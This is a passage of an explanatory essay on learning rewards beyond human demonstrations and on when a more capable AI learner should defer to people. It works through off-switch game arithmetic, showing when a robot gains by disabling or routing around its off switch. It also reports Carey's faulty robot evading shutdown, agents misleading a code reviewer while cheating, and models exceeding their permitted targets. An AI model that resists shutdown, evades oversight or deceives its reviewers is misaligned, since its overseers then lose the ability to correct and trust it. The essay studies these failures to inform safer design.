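|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

The policy with by far the highest score had the worst bound. Brown and colleagues suggest this was because the best demonstration scored only 32, so the data didn't rule out that hitting the upper bricks was bad. A cautious designer would have rejected the policy that surpassed the demonstrators and kept one that played about as well as they did.

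Two extra rankings corrected this. One placed a game by the high-scoring policy above all the demonstrations, and the other placed a game by the idle policy below them. But the first ranking required someone to recognise a game better than any they had been shown.

The bound also covers only the reward functions that the program considers. If the 64 numbers leave out something the person cares about, all 200,000 reward functions leave it out too, so an unsafe policy can still have a bound that looks safe.

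### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

A robot can also ask the person, if it can work out what to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for gaps in the demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot five times how to carry coffee across a table. The cup is always within 3 degrees of upright, but it passes a laptop at distances of 12, 20, 31, 45 and 60 cm. The person clearly took care over the tilt. They may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too focused on the tilt to think about it.

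In Merker and colleagues' model, a feature's effect on behaviour depends on its importance multiplied by the attention the person pays to it. When a feature has no effect, the demonstrations can't show whether it is unimportant or the person wasn't attending to it. Their robot flags features that vary more than expected if the person were attending to them, and a language model filters out those unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then explains what it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

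In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after this explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018. Part of the benefit came from weighting each new demonstration according to which feature it was about. When the researchers applied the same weighting to the unguided demonstrations, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

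*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, describes a method that takes less effort from the person. The robot shows two movements that differ in the neglected feature and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features and starts afresh on the neglected ones. In simulation, this did 13.0% better on average after five questions than a standard way of choosing questions, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case. A second 12-person study found that both the new starting point and telling people which feature to consider improved the learned reward, although the researchers had told the robot which feature was neglected.

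Comparisons like these can cover behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, so they are more useful for extrapolation than further demonstrations. But the robot has to suspect a gap before it can ask about it, and both papers treat consistency as a sign of care. A driver who brakes in the middle of every bend would therefore seem to be doing it on purpose. If a spoon always stays in front of the face, the robot would probably not ask about what lies behind the head.

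People comparing a robot's movements also need to see bad ones. Merker and colleagues showed the movements in simulation because letting a robot carry out arbitrary movements is unsafe, and a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. They cite a 2026 position paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy for the claim that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people reject.

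### Scoring behaviour better than any demonstration

None of these safeguards shows whether a particular reward is right beyond the demonstrations. That takes a score for better behaviour from a source that had no part in training the reward. For a given system, designers could run a test like this:

1. Set aside the best tenth of the demonstrations and learn the reward from the rest.
2. Optimise a policy on that reward and save copies as training goes on.
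3. Mix recordings of those copies with the reserved demonstrations, some complete inactivity, and some attempts that look busy but achieve nothing.
4. Have independent scorers rate them all without knowing where each came from.
5. Compare the scores with the learned reward, looking only at behaviour that the scorers rate above every demonstration used in training, and at any behaviour that the reward rates that highly.

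If the learned reward and the scorers' ratings rise together, the reward stays right at least that far. If the ratings start to fall while the learned reward keeps rising, the designers know where to stop. They can't find that point from accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, as the example of the robot with the spoon shows.

The best way to score work depends on the task. In games and mathematics, designers can use the rules. In medicine or teaching, they could use later results, such as whether patients recover or pupils remember the lesson, but they might wait months for them. If the demonstrators were novices, experts could score work that no novice could produce. A stronger AI model is quicker and cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the reward model if both learned from similar data.

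The demonstrators can do the scoring only if they can recognise work better than their own. Designers can check this by asking them to rank the reserved demonstrations, provided that experts or later results have already established which are best. Scorers who can't rank these correctly are unlikely to do better at judging a policy that outperforms them all. If no suitable scorer exists, the designers have no evidence that more reward means better behaviour beyond the best work that somebody can reliably judge.

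## When a more capable learner should still defer to the human

A learner can outperform every demonstrator and still have a reward function that is wrong in situations nobody has scored, so designers usually want a person to be able to correct or stop it. Showing that the learner is more skilled doesn't settle who should decide when it and the person disagree. A passenger who can't drive can still tell a taxi driver to pull over, and the driver should do it. However, a person who is wrong often enough can do harm by having the final say.

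### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot has thought of an action and has three choices:

- act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first
- propose the action and wait, so that the owner can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

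Suppose a robot with an off switch is considering an action worth +3 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits, an owner who always knows whether the action is good will allow it when it is and stop it when it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even though it expects the action to be good and nobody programmed it to respect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting at once if the owner is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

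If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability q in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 2 × q = 1.8 − 2.6q

This is more than 1.0 only while q is below 0.8/2.6, or about 0.31. With an owner who errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. The limit depends on how confident the robot is and on how bad a mistake would be:

| Value if good or bad | Chance that it is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting pays if the owner errs less than |
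|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 or −2 | 60% | 1.0 | 1.8 − 2.6q | 31% of the time |
| +3 or −2 | 95% | 2.75 | 2.85 − 2.95q | 3% of the time |
| +3 or −50 | 95% | 0.35 | 2.85 − 5.35q | 47% of the time |

A robot that is 95% sure of a low-stakes action will defer only to a human who rarely makes mistakes, and a robot that is completely sure will defer only to one who never does. As a learner finds out more about its owner, it therefore has less reason to wait. Designers can't fix this by keeping the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

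In the last row, the robot would be right 95% of the time if it always acted. The owner errs 40% of the time, but the robot should still defer. Waiting is worth 0.71, about twice as much as acting at once, because the owner stops 60% of the disasters. The advantage of waiting depends on the owner catching some of the disasters. If the owner blocked 40% of the good actions and allowed every disaster, waiting would be worth −0.79.

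Real owners probably err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with noisy rationality. In the first example, an owner with a rationality parameter of 1 allows the good action 95% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting is worth 1.62. If the parameter is 0.1, the owner allows the good action 57% of the time and the bad one 45% of the time, and waiting is worth only 0.67. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

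Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, the toddler is a poor judge of driving, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But the car could still have a switch that a parent or a remote operator controls. When the person in charge is unreliable, designers can look for a better supervisor before they let the machine make the final decision.

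### Obeying people who make mistakes

The off-switch game has only one decision, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a long series of orders. The robot uses the orders so far to infer what the person wants, and can follow each new order or do something else.

A robot that always obeys can't do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the gain takes longer because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants. As the robot learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

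The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose three routes take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and the person tells the robot to take the 25-minute one because it runs along the sea. If the robot's model includes only travel time, the middle route is never the best, whether the person likes short drives or long ones, so the robot treats a sensible order as a mistake and overrides it.

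In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually outperformed the always-obedient robot. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include extra ones rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

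Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, would make sense for some set of preferences in its model. If several don't, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

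The simulated people made only random errors. If a person instead makes a systematic error, like the bad habit in the earlier two-option example, a robot that assumes errors are random would override the occasional order for A and do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

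### When the learner is wrong about what people want

The argument from uncertainty assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. When it isn't, the robot can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands, as Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot is still unsure what the risky action is worth, but it considers only 2 and 54 possible. Both are better than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing the person orders can change its decision.

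The faulty robot causes a disaster in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can score more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to shut down when told. The person can now order the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts the risky one. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the tenth, which is faulty, earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

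Two obvious fixes also fail. A large reward for shutting down makes robots that work properly shut down too, so nobody gains anything. Compensating the robot for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

Milli and colleagues' test wouldn't catch every fault either. For example, a robot might be unable to tell a brake pedal from an accelerator. Whenever the person brakes, the robot records only that they pressed a pedal, which it had predicted correctly. It therefore passes the test, takes over and presses the accelerator when it should brake.

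Carey chose the numbers to make the failure severe, and a reversed sign is an extreme error. Still, designers want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it should work even when the robot's beliefs are wrong. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system, and giving the system a slight incentive to keep that module.

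### Who is better depends on the task

Models can be better or worse than people even within one field. Two studies from August 2026 compared the two at AI safety research and got opposite results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea.

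The researchers' ideas covered seven kinds of failure, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The study also covered only failures that existing tests can measure.

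The agents were skilled at finding methods, but people still chose the tests and set the rules, and a separate model checked the agents' code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

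*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment of research proposals. Ten safety researchers rated proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and models then predicted which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models were close to chance.

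The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although instructed not to. On pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

*TASTE* scored models against the researchers' preferences, so a model that recognised a good proposal the researchers had underrated would have lost a point. The results therefore show that models don't yet predict experts' judgments well, but they don't show whose judgment is better. Finding that out would require carrying out the proposals and seeing which ones worked. One reader on LessWrong also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

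Baig and colleagues report that one expert researcher's initial preference matched another's only 53% of the time. After researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, the preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

If two people are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, 53% agreement implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement implies 80%. In the first off-switch example, waiting for a supervisor is clearly worthwhile if they err 20% of the time, but not if they err 38% of the time. The comparison is rough, since researchers who share a mistake will agree without being right. But it suggests that how designers organise supervision can matter as much as whom they choose to supervise.

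Supervisors also need to look past presentation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower. The gap was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success, so a reviewer who judged mainly by presentation would miss most of the difference.

### What developers ask of their models

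On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use judgment where their instructions run out, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

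In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft concentrates on human control and is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

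Both companies ask models to accept correction without first judging whether the person correcting them is reliable enough. This is closer to Carey's built-in rule than to the off-switch game, where the robot makes that judgment itself. However, the companies' written rules work only if training makes the models follow them.

### What would justify less deference

Before a more capable learner stops deferring to the human, there should be evidence that it respects limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the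 time. Those tests took place in simulated environments and left it unclear whether using the internet was allowed, and a model that respects clear limits can still overstep ambiguous ones.

The other requirement is evidence that human corrections make results worse. Developers could look for it in a trial:

1. Choose decisions that are easy to reverse and that somebody can later score from the results.
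2. Have the model and the person decide separately, before either sees the other's answer.
3. When they disagree, pick at random whose decision to follow.
4. Compare the results, including the worst ones.
5. In a simulation, repeat the trial with copies of the model that have a deliberate error in their goals, and check that people can still stop them.

Suppose the model and the person disagree on 200 of 1,000 decisions, and following the model scores 0.3 more on average in those cases. Letting the model make the final decision then raises the average score by 0.06 per decision. If the person's veto would also prevent rare disasters that each lower the score by 1,000, letting the model decide is better only if those disasters would happen in fewer than 6 in 100,000 decisions.

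Developers would need about 50,000 decisions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is that low. A trial of 1,000 decisions could show that the model usually decides better, but not that the veto is unnecessary.

Developers can let a model choose its own methods long before they let it refuse an order to stop. If the order is a mistake, obeying it usually means losing only some work. Where stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane, designers can specify in advance a safe way to stop, such as pulling over first.
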